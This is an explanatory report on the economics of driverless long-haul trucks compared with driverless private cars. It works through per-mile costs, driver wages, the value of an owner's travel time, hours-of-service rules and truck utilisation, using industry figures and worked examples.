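# Why automating long-haul trucks may pay off earlier than automating passenger cars, despite higher hardware costs

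## The argument and what "pay off" means

Driverless trucks are heavy freight vehicles that drive themselves on set routes, with nobody aboard responsible for the driving. Several American companies have worked on them alongside driverless passenger cars since the mid-2010s. For about as long, people in freight and technology have predicted that the trucks will earn back the cost of the technology before the cars do, even though the equipment that makes a truck driverless costs more than $100,000, on top of about $200,000 for the tractor. The prediction rests on how a truck is used throughout the day and on the wage paid to its driver.

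### The two vehicles

A long-haul truck, in American usage, is a tractor of the heaviest weight class (Class 8) that pulls a trailer between cities, usually for hundreds of miles. A trucking company, or carrier, typically owns it, pays the driver and charges a customer for moving the goods. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* gives the figures for one such trip, 230 miles from Houston to Dallas, which the start-up Bot Auto made with a driverless truck. The load brought in $2.70 a mile, or about $620. A truck with a driver would have cost $2.26 a mile to run, or about $520, leaving its owner roughly $100. Bot Auto's truck cost $1.89 a mile, leaving the company nearly twice as much.

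Someone in the household drives a private car unpaid, its trips earn nothing, and it is parked the rest of the time. If the car drove itself, the owner would gain free time, which the World Economic Forum's *Trucks could lead the revolution in self-driving vehicles* (2016) illustrated with "quiet naps on the commute home". People would pay something for that time, perhaps a good deal, but the household would not save a driver's wage.

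### Driverless operation, the autonomy kit and cost per mile

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Ezzy (2026), who handles government relations for the truck developer Aurora, summarized them in slides for a California Transportation Commission meeting. At Level 2, the vehicle can steer and accelerate, but the driver stays in charge. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. Level 4 vehicles need no driver within set roads and conditions, and "driverless" in this report means Level 4. Carriers still have to pay a driver for any truck below Level 4.

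A truck can drive itself and still carry a paid observer. As of Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), one of the company's partners still wanted an observer aboard, but Aurora expected its next generation of trucks to run without one.

The autonomy kit is the hardware that replaces the driver. It consists of sensors, computers, and backup braking, steering and power, which are needed because no driver can take over if a main system fails. MIT Technology Review's *Self-Driving Trucks* (2017) described an early version from the start-up Otto. It had four forward-facing cameras, radar, a lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser pulses), a liquid-cooled computer, and actuators that moved the truck's own steering, throttle and brakes. The lidar alone cost Otto about $100,000. Axios now puts the cost of the hardware and software together at $125,000 to $150,000, and reports a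 Goldman Sachs forecast that it will fall to between $35,000 and $40,000 by 2035.

Carriers weigh a purchase like that against a wage by converting everything to an all-in cost per mile. They add up truck payments, insurance, fuel, maintenance, wages, tolls and other costs, then divide by the miles driven. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), which publishes the industry's standard benchmark, found an average of $2.336 per mile for 2025, the highest in its survey's history, or $1.854 without fuel (ATRI, 2026). Driver wages and benefits made up $1.028 of the total, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026), and tractor payments made up $0.283, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). On average, carriers therefore spend more than three times as much on the driver as on tractor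 payments.

These totals are harder to compare for driverless trucks. According to Axios, Goldman Sachs estimates that a driverless truck costs around $8.60 a mile today and will undercut the human-driven truck in 2028. Bot Auto's figure of $1.89 is less than a quarter of that cost. The two figures probably cover different expenses. A company can count only what one trip consumed, or it can also include its support staff and depots, which gives a far larger number because those expenses are spread over the very few trucks it has so far.

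### The five premises

The case for automating trucks before cars developed piecemeal. *Why trucks will drive themselves before cars do*, an early Vox article reprinted by Supply Chain 247, already made most of it, citing paid drivers, legal limits on driving hours, simpler roads and professional owners. Truck makers also favored it. In Scientific American's *Driverless Big Rigs Nearly Road Ready*, Daniela Gerd tom Markotten of Mercedes-Benz Trucks called the technology "even more important for large vehicles than it is for passenger cars". The argument has five premises.

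1. Autonomy replaces paid labour in a truck and unpaid time in a private car.
2. A truck drives many more miles a year than a private car, and a driverless truck can drive more still.
3. Even a much dearer autonomy kit therefore costs little against what it saves.
4. Fleets buy vehicles on calculated cost.
5. The technology is ready, and the law permits it, for trucks no later than for cars.

From these it is supposed to follow that driverless trucks pay off earlier than driverless cars.

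The argument starts from the driver's wage, which is a carrier's largest expense. Automating a truck saves most of that expense, but some of the saving goes to remote support, the staff who watch the vehicles from afar and help when they are stuck. A household doesn't pay anyone to drive its car, so automating the car saves it no wages.

The saving grows with the miles a truck drives. ATRI's average truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025, many times what a household car does. Federal hours-of-service rules limit that mileage by allowing a driver only 11 hours of driving before a long rest. Aurora has run driverless trucks on a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which one driver would have to cover at an average of 91 miles an hour to stay within the limit. The company says its trucks can halve the transit time, Trucking Dive reports.

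The claim about the kit is an inference from the wage and the mileage, and it holds only if the numbers are right. Write K for the price of the kit, v for the per-mile value of autonomy (what the operator gains per mile when nobody has to drive, before paying for the technology) and m for miles per year. Then, leaving out interest and running costs:

payback period = K / (v × m)

A truck kit can cost ten times as much as a car kit and still pay back sooner if it saves more than ten times as much per year. In general, the truck kit pays back sooner when the ratio of yearly savings, truck to car, is higher than the ratio of prices. For a private car, v is hard to estimate because it is the amount someone would pay to rest instead of drive.

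Otto's plans show how much payback depends on v. The company wanted a retrofit that paid for itself in one or two years, and MIT Technology Review estimated that this meant a price of about $30,000. That implies a saving of only $15,000 to $30,000 a year, because Otto planned to keep a paid driver in the cab, resting while the truck cruised. It expected the gains to come from longer running hours and lower fuel use.

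Who buys the vehicles also matters. Quartz's *Soon American highways could be overrun with self-driving trucks* pointed out that private owners replace one car at a time, while a fleet can replace dozens of vehicles at once. Trucking Dive reports that the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines plans to own 500 trucks that run on Aurora's system, though so far under a memorandum of understanding. Fleet adoption can also start later, however, because a household may buy a driverless car for comfort without expecting it to pay for itself, while a carrier that calculates the return will refuse driverless trucks until the purchase makes financial sense, and then may order hundreds.

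Readiness is the most contested of the five premises. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, argued in GeekWire's *The road ahead for autonomous vehicles* that a mile of freeway in Texas is much like a mile of freeway in Minnesota or California, whereas in San Francisco an intersection five blocks away has different people and different geometry. A developer that has mastered one highway has therefore done much of the work needed for the next. MIT Technology Review instead stressed how hard trucks are to control. A truck at 55 miles an hour needs well over the length of a football field to stop and has about six inches of spare lane on either side. It also can't swerve without risking a jackknife, so many of the avoidance methods that work for cars don't work for trucks. Both points can be right, because highways may be easier to learn and trucks may be harder to control. The title of George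 (2024), *Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected*, fairly summarized the mood by that year.

### Three meanings of "pay off earlier"

People who say that trucks will pay off earlier can mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

The payback period is the time it takes for a single vehicle's yearly savings to add up to its extra purchase cost, counted from the day of purchase.

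The purchase date is the first year in which a buyer can get the vehicle, use it legally, and gain financially by doing so. Goldman's forecast that driverless trucks will become cheaper than human-driven ones in 2028 is a claim about this date.

Research recovery concerns the developer, who spends money for years before selling anything and wants to earn it back from the margin on each vehicle or mile.

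An example with invented numbers shows how these meanings of "pay off" can give different answers. Suppose a truck kit costs $150,000 and saves a carrier $75,000 a year, while a car kit costs $10,000 and is worth $2,000 a year to a household. The truck kit pays for itself in two years and the car kit in five. If regulators allow the car in 2027 and the truck in 2033, a household that buys immediately breaks even by 2032, before any carrier can order a truck. If each developer has spent $5 billion and clears $20,000 on a truck kit or $2,000 on a car kit, the truck developer must sell 250,000 kits to recover its money and the car developer 2.5 million. The payback periods and launch dates are not enough to determine which developer does so first.

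Aurora's accounts show a real example of this gap. The company plans to sell Driver as a Service, in which the fleet owns the truck and pays Aurora a fee for each mile driven. Aurora is aiming for $0.85 a mile or more, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. At $0.85, a carrier that now spends the average $1.028 a mile on a driver would save up to 18 cents a mile from the first mile, before any extra it pays for the truck. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, and Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) gives its 2025 loss as $816 million. Even if every cent of an $0.85 fee were profit, earning back the 2025 loss would take 960 million miles, or about 11,000 trucks each running ATRI's average distance for a year.

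Wages, mileage and the price of the kit affect the payback period, while readiness, law and how strictly the buyer does the sums affect the purchase date. None of the five premises addresses whether the developer recovers its research spending, which depends on how many vehicles it can sell and how much it has already spent. So someone could accept the whole argument and still think investing in a truck developer is a bad idea.

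### Private cars and robotaxis

The argument compares trucks with privately owned cars. CCJ, a trucking trade magazine, reported that driverless vehicles did not yet make much economic sense for consumers, so many analysts expected the first ones on the road to be commercial trucks rather than family sedans. Quartz also drew the contrast with individual owners.

A robotaxi is a driverless passenger car that sells rides. Like an automated truck, it replaces a paid driver, can work for much of the day, and is bought by a business that counts its costs, so the truck's advantages over it are only a matter of degree. Urmson made this comparison in the GeekWire interview, saying that truck drivers earn three times as much as ride-hailing drivers and that American trucking is a $700 billion industry, compared with $35 billion for ride-hailing. He was explaining his own company's choice of product,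 so he had reason to make the gap look wide. The strength of the claim that trucks come first therefore depends on which kind of car they are compared with.

### Where both stand in late 2026

Driverless trucks operate commercially in the United States on a small scale. Aurora's had covered 440,000 miles by June, after a decade in which the industry repeatedly seemed about to take off (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). Aurora launched its second-generation truck in July (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). In September, Kodiak was still completing the safety case for its long-haul service, which it planned to launch by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak*). Volvo's autonomous-truck unit plans to remove its safety drivers in early 2027 (FreightWaves, *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to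 remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*). California issued its first permits for testing driverless trucks only in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Driverless cars are used much more. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, serves the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In September it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, all in robotaxis rather than cars owned by households (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

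## What a driverless mile is worth: paid drivers and unpaid owners

The payback formula from the previous section depends on v, the per-mile value of autonomy. For a vehicle with one person at the wheel, v is the hourly cost of that person's driving divided by the vehicle's average speed:

v = w / s

If w is in dollars per hour and s is in miles per hour, v is in dollars per mile. For an employed driver, w is pay plus benefits. For an owner who drives unpaid, w is the value that person places on an hour free from driving, which pay records don't include.

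Slow vehicles have a high v because their drivers' hourly cost is spread over fewer miles. A driver who costs $40 an hour adds 67 cents to each mile at 60 miles an hour, $2 at 20 miles an hour and $8 at 5. A tractor that moves trailers around a yard therefore has a far higher v than the same tractor on an interstate, and a delivery van in city traffic falls in between.

A high v does not guarantee a large saving, because a slow vehicle covers few miles. If somebody would have spent h hours a year driving it, the vehicle covers s × h miles, and speed drops out of the yearly sum:

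v × m = (w / s) × (s × h) = w × h

So the yearly saving is the cost of an hour times the number of hours. Trucking companies still calculate in miles, because they quote freight rates by the mile and often pay drivers that way.

The average speed should count all of the driver's working time, including time at the loading dock. CDLLife's *Fuel costs down but trucking ‘severely squeezed’ by low rates* puts ATRI's average cost of running a truck in 2024 at $90.89 an hour, and FreightWaves' *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25* (2026) puts it at $2.260 a mile. Together they imply an average of about 40 miles an hour, well below highway speed, partly because trucks spend time waiting. In 2025 trucks spent an average of 1 hour and 49 minutes at each stop, according to CCJ's *Trucking cost per mile sets new record high* (2026). A 230-mile load at 60 miles an hour, with a stop that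 long at each end, takes about seven and a half hours, or an average of 31 miles an hour. Carriers do not bear the full cost of that time, since many pay long-haul drivers by the mile, which leaves the drivers to bear much of the cost of waiting.

### The driver in a carrier's accounts

ATRI divides the average 2025 cost of running a truck into ten items, each covered in FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026). The last column multiplies each item's cost per mile by the average truck's 85,991 miles.

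| Cost | Per mile | Share of total | Per truck per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | $0.818 | 35% | $70,300 |
| Fuel | $0.482 | 21% | $41,400 |
| Truck payments | $0.283 | 12% | $24,300 |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | 9% | $18,500 |
| Driver benefits | $0.210 | 9% | $18,100 |
| Trailer payments | $0.121 | 5% | $10,400 |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | 5% | $9,100 |
| Tires | $0.050 | 2% | $4,300 |
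| Tolls | $0.043 | 2% | $3,700 |
| Permits and licenses | $0.008 | under 1% | $700 |
| **Total** | **$2.336** | **100%** | **$200,900** |

The driver's $1.028 a mile adds up to about $88,400 a year for each truck, or roughly $41 an hour at 40 miles an hour. Caltrans (2026), California's transportation department, lists the federal government's slightly lower estimate of $37.20 an hour, or 93 cents a mile at the same speed.

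Savings would vary by carrier. FleetOwner reports that driver pay and benefits cost $1.10 a mile in the Northeast and $0.934 in the Midwest. The type of freight matters more. Among fleets of 101 to 250 trucks, FreightWaves reports average wages of 95.3 cents a mile at specialized carriers and 72.5 cents at truckload carriers, which haul full trailers for a single customer. Driverless trucks are also best placed to take over truckload work. With average benefits added, such a truckload carrier spends about 93 cents a mile on its driver. If it paid the 85 cents that Aurora hopes to charge, it would save about 8 cents a mile, less than half the saving at the industry's average driver cost.

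However, ATRI's table has no item for recruiting or training, and carriers do a great deal of both. FreightWaves reports that driver turnover averaged 44.2% in 2025, reaching 70.7% at truckload carriers with more than 1,000 trucks, compared with 32% at fleets with fewer than 26. New drivers received an average starting bonus of $1,733. At 70.7% turnover, those bonuses cost a large truckload carrier about $1,225 per truck per year, or 1.4 cents a mile, though some of that may already be in the wage figure.

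Recruiters, training and idle trucks cost more than the bonus. Truck payments alone are about $67 for each day a truck sits without a driver. If replacing a driver costs $10,000 in total, a round number for illustration, the large truckload carrier would spend about 8 cents a mile on turnover and the small fleet less than 4. Turnover therefore raises v, but by less than a tenth even where turnover is highest.

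### The dispute over a driver shortage

Advocates of driverless trucks often cite a shortage of drivers as well as the cost of employing them. The American Trucking Associations, the carriers' main trade group, has warned for years that the industry lacks tens of thousands of drivers. Many labour economists doubt this. They argue that an employer who cannot fill a job can offer higher pay, and that if carriers complain of a shortage for decades without raising pay enough to end it, the problem is the pay and the weeks away from home. They also distinguish turnover from shortage, since a driver who moves from one carrier to another costs the first carrier money but does not reduce the number of drivers in the industry.

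The 2025 figures fit the economists' account better. *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that driver wages rose 2.5% while prices rose 2.7%, and that wages had also lagged inflation the year before. Starting bonuses fell by 18%, which would be surprising if carriers were desperate for drivers. Long-distance trucking did employ far fewer people than before the pandemic, and ATRI found that carriers had no driver for 10% of their trucks, but it attributes the parked trucks to a lack of freight. ATRI is the industry's own research body, so it has no obvious motive to play down a shortage.

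The evidence for 2026 is more mixed. Average weekly pay passed $1,300 for the first time in January and February, then fell in March and April even as carriers added drivers, according to federal data in ATRI's report. ATRI expected wages to stay roughly stable. In July, FreightWaves called that forecast already "somewhat out of date", and FleetOwner reported that executives at three of the largest carriers, J.B. Hunt, Schneider and Werner, were preparing for driver pay to rise. Freight rates had also begun to rise, though ATRI attributed this mostly to carriers cutting their fleets rather than customers shipping more.

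The dispute over whether there is a driver shortage matters less to the value of autonomy than its prominence suggests. If the shortage is real, today's wage is too low to attract enough drivers. If carriers had to raise wages by 10%, v would go up by about 8 cents a mile, or $7,000 per truck per year. That would strengthen the case for driverless trucks, but a carrier that spends $1.03 a mile on a driver can save most of that money whether or not drivers are scarce.

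### What an hour at the wheel costs an owner

Household driving is unpaid, so economists infer the value of that time from people's choices, such as whether they will pay a toll to avoid a slower free road. The value of travel time is the amount a traveler would pay to spend an hour less on the road, and federal agencies use it to decide whether a new road is worth building. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) sets the value for personal trips at 50% of hourly household income for local travel, with a plausible range of 35% to 60%, and at 70% for travel between cities. For people who drive for a living, it is 100% of pay and benefits.

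In the department's 2015 figures, the median household's income and a truck driver's pay and benefits both happened to come to $27.20 an hour. An hour at the wheel counted as $27.20 for the truck driver and $13.60 for someone driving to the shops, and the difference came entirely from the department's rule for personal time. The department gives several reasons for valuing personal time at less than earnings: employers pay taxes and benefits on top of wages, most employees cannot turn a saved half hour into extra pay, and one income often supports several people. The current value for personal travel is $21.80 an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026).

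Those values apply to an hour of travel that disappears. A driverless car does not make it disappear, because the owner still sits in the car for the same hour, only without driving. The department's 2016 guidance covers this kind of improvement as well, using seats on a train or bus. It values a standing passenger's time at 100% of hourly income and a seated passenger's at 50%, so giving the passenger a seat is worth the difference. The same reasoning applies to an owner who stops driving. If T is the value of travel time and r is the share of the burden that riding relieves, then

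v = r × T / s

The department assumes that the average car carries 1.52 people, but only the driver gains this benefit, because the passengers were already free from driving.

The share r is the least certain number in the calculation. Hardly anyone has owned a car that needs no driver, so researchers mostly ask people to choose between hypothetical trips. Their estimates range from no relief to about two-fifths, and the larger figures are usually for commuting. *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019) used a survey of 512 Sydney residents and concluded that driverless cars should not be expected to change the value of travel time. One explanation it considers is that people are wary of a technology they have never used, in which case r should rise as they get used to it. Another is that people who read or work while traveling are mostly passing the time, so r may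 stay low. *Reduced value of time for autonomous vehicle users* argues that the value of travel time could even increase, which would make riding a worse use of an hour than driving.

A quarter is a reasonable middle figure. Take an owner who values travel time at $20 an hour and drives at an average of 30 miles an hour:

v = 0.25 × $20 / 30 ≈ $0.17 a mile

This owner drives 12,000 miles a year, which takes 400 hours. Being relieved of the driving is worth $5 an hour, or $2,000 a year, which comes to about 17 cents a mile. The average carrier's figure of $1.03 a mile is about six times as much. Since the truck also covers about seven times as many miles, its yearly saving is 44 times as large.

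No value of r closes that gap. If the owner did not mind riding at all, r would be 1, and automating the car would be worth 67 cents a mile, or $8,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of what the truck saves.

### What buyers offer and what Tesla charges

Another way to estimate the value is to ask people what they would pay for the car. Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?*, asked 1,260 Americans to choose between hypothetical cars that differed in price, energy efficiency and automation. They estimated that the average household would pay about $3,500 extra for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. Spread over five years of driving, $4,900 comes to 8 cents a mile, half the figure in the worked example. The figure may be lower because people discount future comfort heavily or because they doubted that the technology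 would work.

In slides on the same study, Leard said that people buy the technology if they are willing to pay more than it costs. He gave cost estimates from $10,000 to $100,000, so even the lowest was twice what the average household would pay. But carmakers need only enough households willing to pay more than the price. In *Willingness to Pay for Conditional Automated Driving among Segments of Potential Buyers*, Skjeret, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2023) therefore surveyed 8,084 people in seven European countries about Level 3 cars and divided them into groups of potential buyers.

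Since then, Tesla has put a price on partial automation. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* lists a supervised Level 2 system at $99 a month. The owner is still legally the driver and can't rest on the way. Until February 2026, customers could instead pay $8,000 once, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). That equals nearly seven years of subscription.

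Many of Tesla's customers think partial relief from driving is worth $99 a month. Tesla reports that 75% of its new cars delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 came with the system, up from 55% in the second (Stumpf, *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*). It counts 1.74 million subscriptions worldwide, but that total includes people who bought the system outright, and the chief executive's pay depends partly on the number (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). Tesla's buyers are also unusual, since many presumably chose the brand for this feature. Stumpf notes that consumers in general largely reject car subscriptions.

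In November 2026 Tesla offered a limited group of customers the Cybercab, its purpose-built driverless car, for private use at $29,990 plus a subscription of $299 a month, according to *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (EconoTimes, 2026). Owners may use it only within areas that Tesla sets and can change. The subscription costs $200 a month more than the supervised system. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that difference is 20 cents a mile, close to the 17 cents in the worked example. The match may be a coincidence, and a price chosen for a small group of early customers doesn't show how many households would pay it.

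The table sets these figures beside the truck's, with the car at 12,000 miles a year.

| Estimate | Per mile | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Truck: driver pay and benefits (ATRI) | $1.03 | $88,400 |
| Car: worked example | $0.17 | $2,000 |
| Car: average offer for full automation, over five years (Daziano and colleagues) | $0.08 | $980 |
| Car: supervised system (Tesla) | $0.10 | $1,188 |
| Car: Cybercab subscription (EconoTimes) | $0.30 | $3,588 |

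Even the highest car figure is about a twenty-fifth of the truck's yearly saving.

### What these sums leave out

Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the truck, secure the load, notice soft tires and deal with staff at the customer's gate. A carrier without a driver has to pay others, such as yard staff, mechanics or remote support, to do at least some of this, so the $1.03 is an upper limit on the saving. If these replacements cost a quarter as much as the driver, the carrier would still save 77 cents a mile. The saving would fall to the 17 cents of the worked example only if they cost 84% as much.

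The driver's wage also doesn't include the customer's gain from faster delivery. Goods on the road tie up money, and delivering them sooner saves interest on their value, according to U.S. Department of Transportation guidance. This saving is small for most freight. On a $100,000 load at 7% a year, the interest is about 80 cents an hour, compared with roughly $41 for the driver. Speed is worth more for fresh food and urgent parts, but the department found freight too varied to recommend a single figure.

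Some owners also value their time much more than the average. Huda, Currie and Kamruzzaman (2024), in *Measuring the relative impact of factors influencing autonomous vehicle value of travel*, pooled 24 studies and found that income affected the value of time in a driverless car more than any other factor. High earners would pay AU$8 more than low earners to shorten the ride by an hour. If an owner values an hour at $80 and a driverless car relieves half the burden of driving, v is $1.33 a mile at 30 miles an hour, which is more than the average carrier saves. A driverless car could repay its cost quickly for such an owner, so carmakers have good reason to sell to these people first.

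Few owners value their time this highly, though. The federal rule values time at 50% of hourly household income, so someone whose time is worth $80 an hour lives in a household earning about $333,000 a year. Even this owner drives only 12,000 miles a year, which makes the yearly value $16,000, less than a fifth of the truck's. The argument that automation pays off earlier for trucks than for private cars holds for typical owners but fails for some rich ones, depending on what the car's kit costs.

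This calculation works least well for people who cannot drive. A blind person spends no hours at the wheel, so the formula gives a value of zero, even though a self-driving car might make jobs, friends and medical care easier to reach. A better measure than any wage is what that person would otherwise pay for rides. Two $25 taxi rides a week cost $2,600 a year, far less than $88,400 and less than the Cybercab's subscription alone. Many people who cannot drive would therefore do better to buy rides from a robotaxi company than to buy a car.

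The estimate above assumes a family gains a quarter of the value of the driver's time, but it gains more on trips the driver can skip. When a parent stays at home while the car takes a teenager to practice, the parent gets back all of the driving time, worth 67 cents a mile at $20 an hour. If a quarter of the household's 12,000 miles were such trips, the yearly value would rise from $2,000 to $3,500.

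## Utilisation: how many miles a truck and a car can work

Automation saves more when it replaces more hours of driving. Much of a truck's advantage over a private car therefore comes from its utilisation, or how much of the time it works. Carriers measure utilisation in hours in motion, miles per year or loaded miles, and the same truck can score high on one measure and low on another.

Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes a plan for driverless trucks to run a 60-mile route for more than 20 hours a day, carrying sand for Detmar Logistics, which hauls it to oil and gas sites in West Texas. The trucks had begun running the route with nobody behind the wheel by July, according to Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If such a truck averages 45 miles an hour and spends 40 minutes loading or unloading at each end, a one-way trip takes two hours.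 The truck can then make ten trips in a 20-hour day, covering 600 miles in just over 13 hours of driving. Sand travels in only one direction, so 300 of those miles are empty.

The hours a vehicle spends moving determine how much driving labour automation saves, and the miles it covers each year determine the equipment cost per mile. Customers pay only for loaded miles, so carriers have to charge enough for those to cover the cost of the empty ones.

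### How much of the time each vehicle stands still

American drivers spend about an hour a day driving and cover about 30 miles, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's American Driving Survey. That is about 11,000 miles a year, close to the 12,000 in the earlier example. At an hour a day, a car with one regular driver is parked about 96% of the time. The country has more registered vehicles than licensed drivers, so the average vehicle is driven even less.

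The average truck also stands still most of the time. Driving ATRI's yearly average of 85,991 miles at 60 miles an hour takes about 1,430 hours, or 16% of the year. The truck moves for roughly four times as many hours as the car and travels about twice as fast, so it covers seven times as many miles.

A driverless car would probably travel further than an ordinary one. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Harb and colleagues (2018) gave 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week to imitate owning one, and their mileage rose by 83%. The same increase would take a car driven 12,000 miles a year to about 22,000. This is weak evidence from a small, short trial, and some of the new trips must have been ones that nobody had thought worth driving before. A household also needs its car for far fewer hours than the car could run. A truck that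 carries other people's goods isn't limited in this way, so its owner has more to gain from removing the legal limit on drivers' hours.

### The hours-of-service rules

Federal law limits truck drivers' hours to keep tired people off the road. For a driver carrying freight between states, the main rules work like this:

1. A driver who has had 10 consecutive hours off may start a shift.
2. The driver may then drive for up to 11 hours, all of them within 14 hours of starting work. The 14-hour clock keeps running during meals, fueling and waits at a loading dock.
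3. After eight hours of driving, the driver must take at least 30 minutes away from the wheel.
4. A driver who has worked 70 hours in eight days, counting loading and paperwork as well as driving, may not drive again until some of those hours drop out of the eight-day count. Taking 34 consecutive hours off resets the count to zero. Carriers that do not operate every day use a limit of 60 hours in seven days.

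Drivers with a bunk in the cab can split the 10 hours off into two periods. Electronic devices wired to the engine record driving time, so drivers cannot stretch the limits as easily as they could with paper logbooks.

The weekly cap of 70 working hours matters as much as the daily one. A driver who does two hours of other work for every 11 hours of driving can drive for about 59 hours within that cap. Those 70 hours and a 34-hour reset fit into one week, so at 60 miles an hour the driver could cover about 3,550 miles a week. ATRI's average truck covers about 1,650, less than half as much, so something other than the legal limit is holding down most trucks' mileage.

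### Why drivers drive less than the law allows

David Correll, a researcher at MIT, told a congressional committee in 2021 that long-haul truckload drivers averaged 6.5 hours of driving per working day, which leaves about 40% of their legal driving time unused. He attributed much of the loss to how warehouses schedule and handle trucks. He estimated that 18 more minutes of driving a day from each existing driver would make up for the driver shortage that carriers were complaining about.

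Customers usually get about two hours to load or unload a truck before the carrier can charge for the delay. Truckers call the waiting beyond that detention, and ATRI's 2024 study found that it occurred at 39% of stops. A driver who loses three hours at a dock may still have eight hours of legal driving left but only five hours before the 14-hour clock runs out. Drivers in an earlier ATRI study also gave up an average of 56 minutes of driving a day by stopping early, because they feared finding every parking space taken later on.

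A driverless truck does not need to stop for sleep or find overnight parking, but it still has to wait at the same docks. Using the figures above, a driver who drives for 6.5 hours a day at 60 miles an hour covers 390 miles, so ATRI's average truck works about 220 days a year. If a driverless truck spent the same share of its working time waiting, but worked 24 hours a day instead of 14, it would drive for about 11 hours a day and cover 670 miles. Over 220 days, that is 147,000 miles, or 71% more than today's average. If it also worked on the other 145 days, it would reach 244,000 miles.

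The first of these gains requires docks that accept trucks at night. The second also requires freight to move on weekends and holidays, and a truck that never goes to the workshop. The estimate is rough because it combines ATRI's fleet-wide average with Correll's figure for one type of driver, but it suggests mileage could rise by between two-thirds and a little under threefold.

### Fort Worth to Phoenix with one driver, two and none

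Developers' favorite example is the route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, because it is just too long for one shift. The 1,000-mile trip takes more than 15 hours of continuous driving, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments*. Aurora (2022) gave a consistent estimate for the first part of the route, about nine hours for the little over 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso.

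One driver can legally drive for 11 of the 15 driving hours, with a half-hour break, and gets about 730 miles from Fort Worth. The driver must then rest for 10 hours before driving the last four, so the whole trip takes 25.5 hours. In FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds*, former fleet manager Thomas Wasson puts the usual distance before the long rest at 500 to 750 miles, so 730 is close to the most a driver can cover.

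Two drivers, known as a team, can keep the truck moving by taking turns. One drives for seven and a half hours while the other rests in the bunk, then they swap. Neither reaches a legal limit, and the trip takes about 15 hours, the same as for a truck without a driver.

| | One driver | Team | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Compulsory breaks, in hours | 10.5 | 0 | 0 |
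| Total hours | 25.5 | 15 | 15 |
| One-way trips a week, at most | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The last row uses the 59 hours a week that the cap allows each driver to drive. The driverless truck has no cap, but it waits 1 hour and 49 minutes, ATRI's average, at each end of every trip. All three columns leave out fueling.

A driverless truck cuts the single driver's time of 25.5 hours by 41%, to about 15 hours. Aurora promises to halve the time, which would be accurate if the driver took 30 hours. That could easily happen after a long wait at the dock.

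Compared with a two-driver team, a driverless truck saves no time on a trip and gains at most one trip a week. Its advantage is that the carrier no longer has to find and pay two people. Teams are also the best evidence on whether customers want trucks that run around the clock, since carriers have been able to offer that for decades. Most long-haul trucks still have one driver, partly because few people want to live in a cab with a colleague, and partly because most freight does not need to arrive ten hours sooner, at least not at the price of a second driver. A driverless truck would remove the first obstacle. The small number of teams doesn't show how much each reason matters, so it is hard to say how much demand there would be for cheap round-the-clock trucking.

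### Aurora's 4,000 miles a week

The best evidence of how far driverless trucks travel in practice comes from Aurora's work for the carrier Werner. In May 2026 Aurora reported that these trucks were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week, which it converted to a yearly rate of more than 225,000 miles per truck. That would be 2.6 times ATRI's average. Exactly 4,000 miles a week would come to 208,000 miles a year, so the yearly rate is equivalent to about 4,300 miles a week.

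Even at Aurora's 4,000 miles a week, a truck stands still most of the time, because driving that far at 60 miles an hour takes 67 of the week's 168 hours. A single driver working the legal maximum could cover about 3,550 miles, and a team could cover far more. Aurora's figure is therefore impressive compared with what trucks usually cover, but less so compared with what they could already cover with human drivers.

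The figure came from a small number of trucks. On the day of the announcement, Aurora's Chris Urmson told analysts that "about a handful" were running driverless (Aurora, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company had reached 10 in December, then cut the number to free trucks for testing new routes and preparing its next model.

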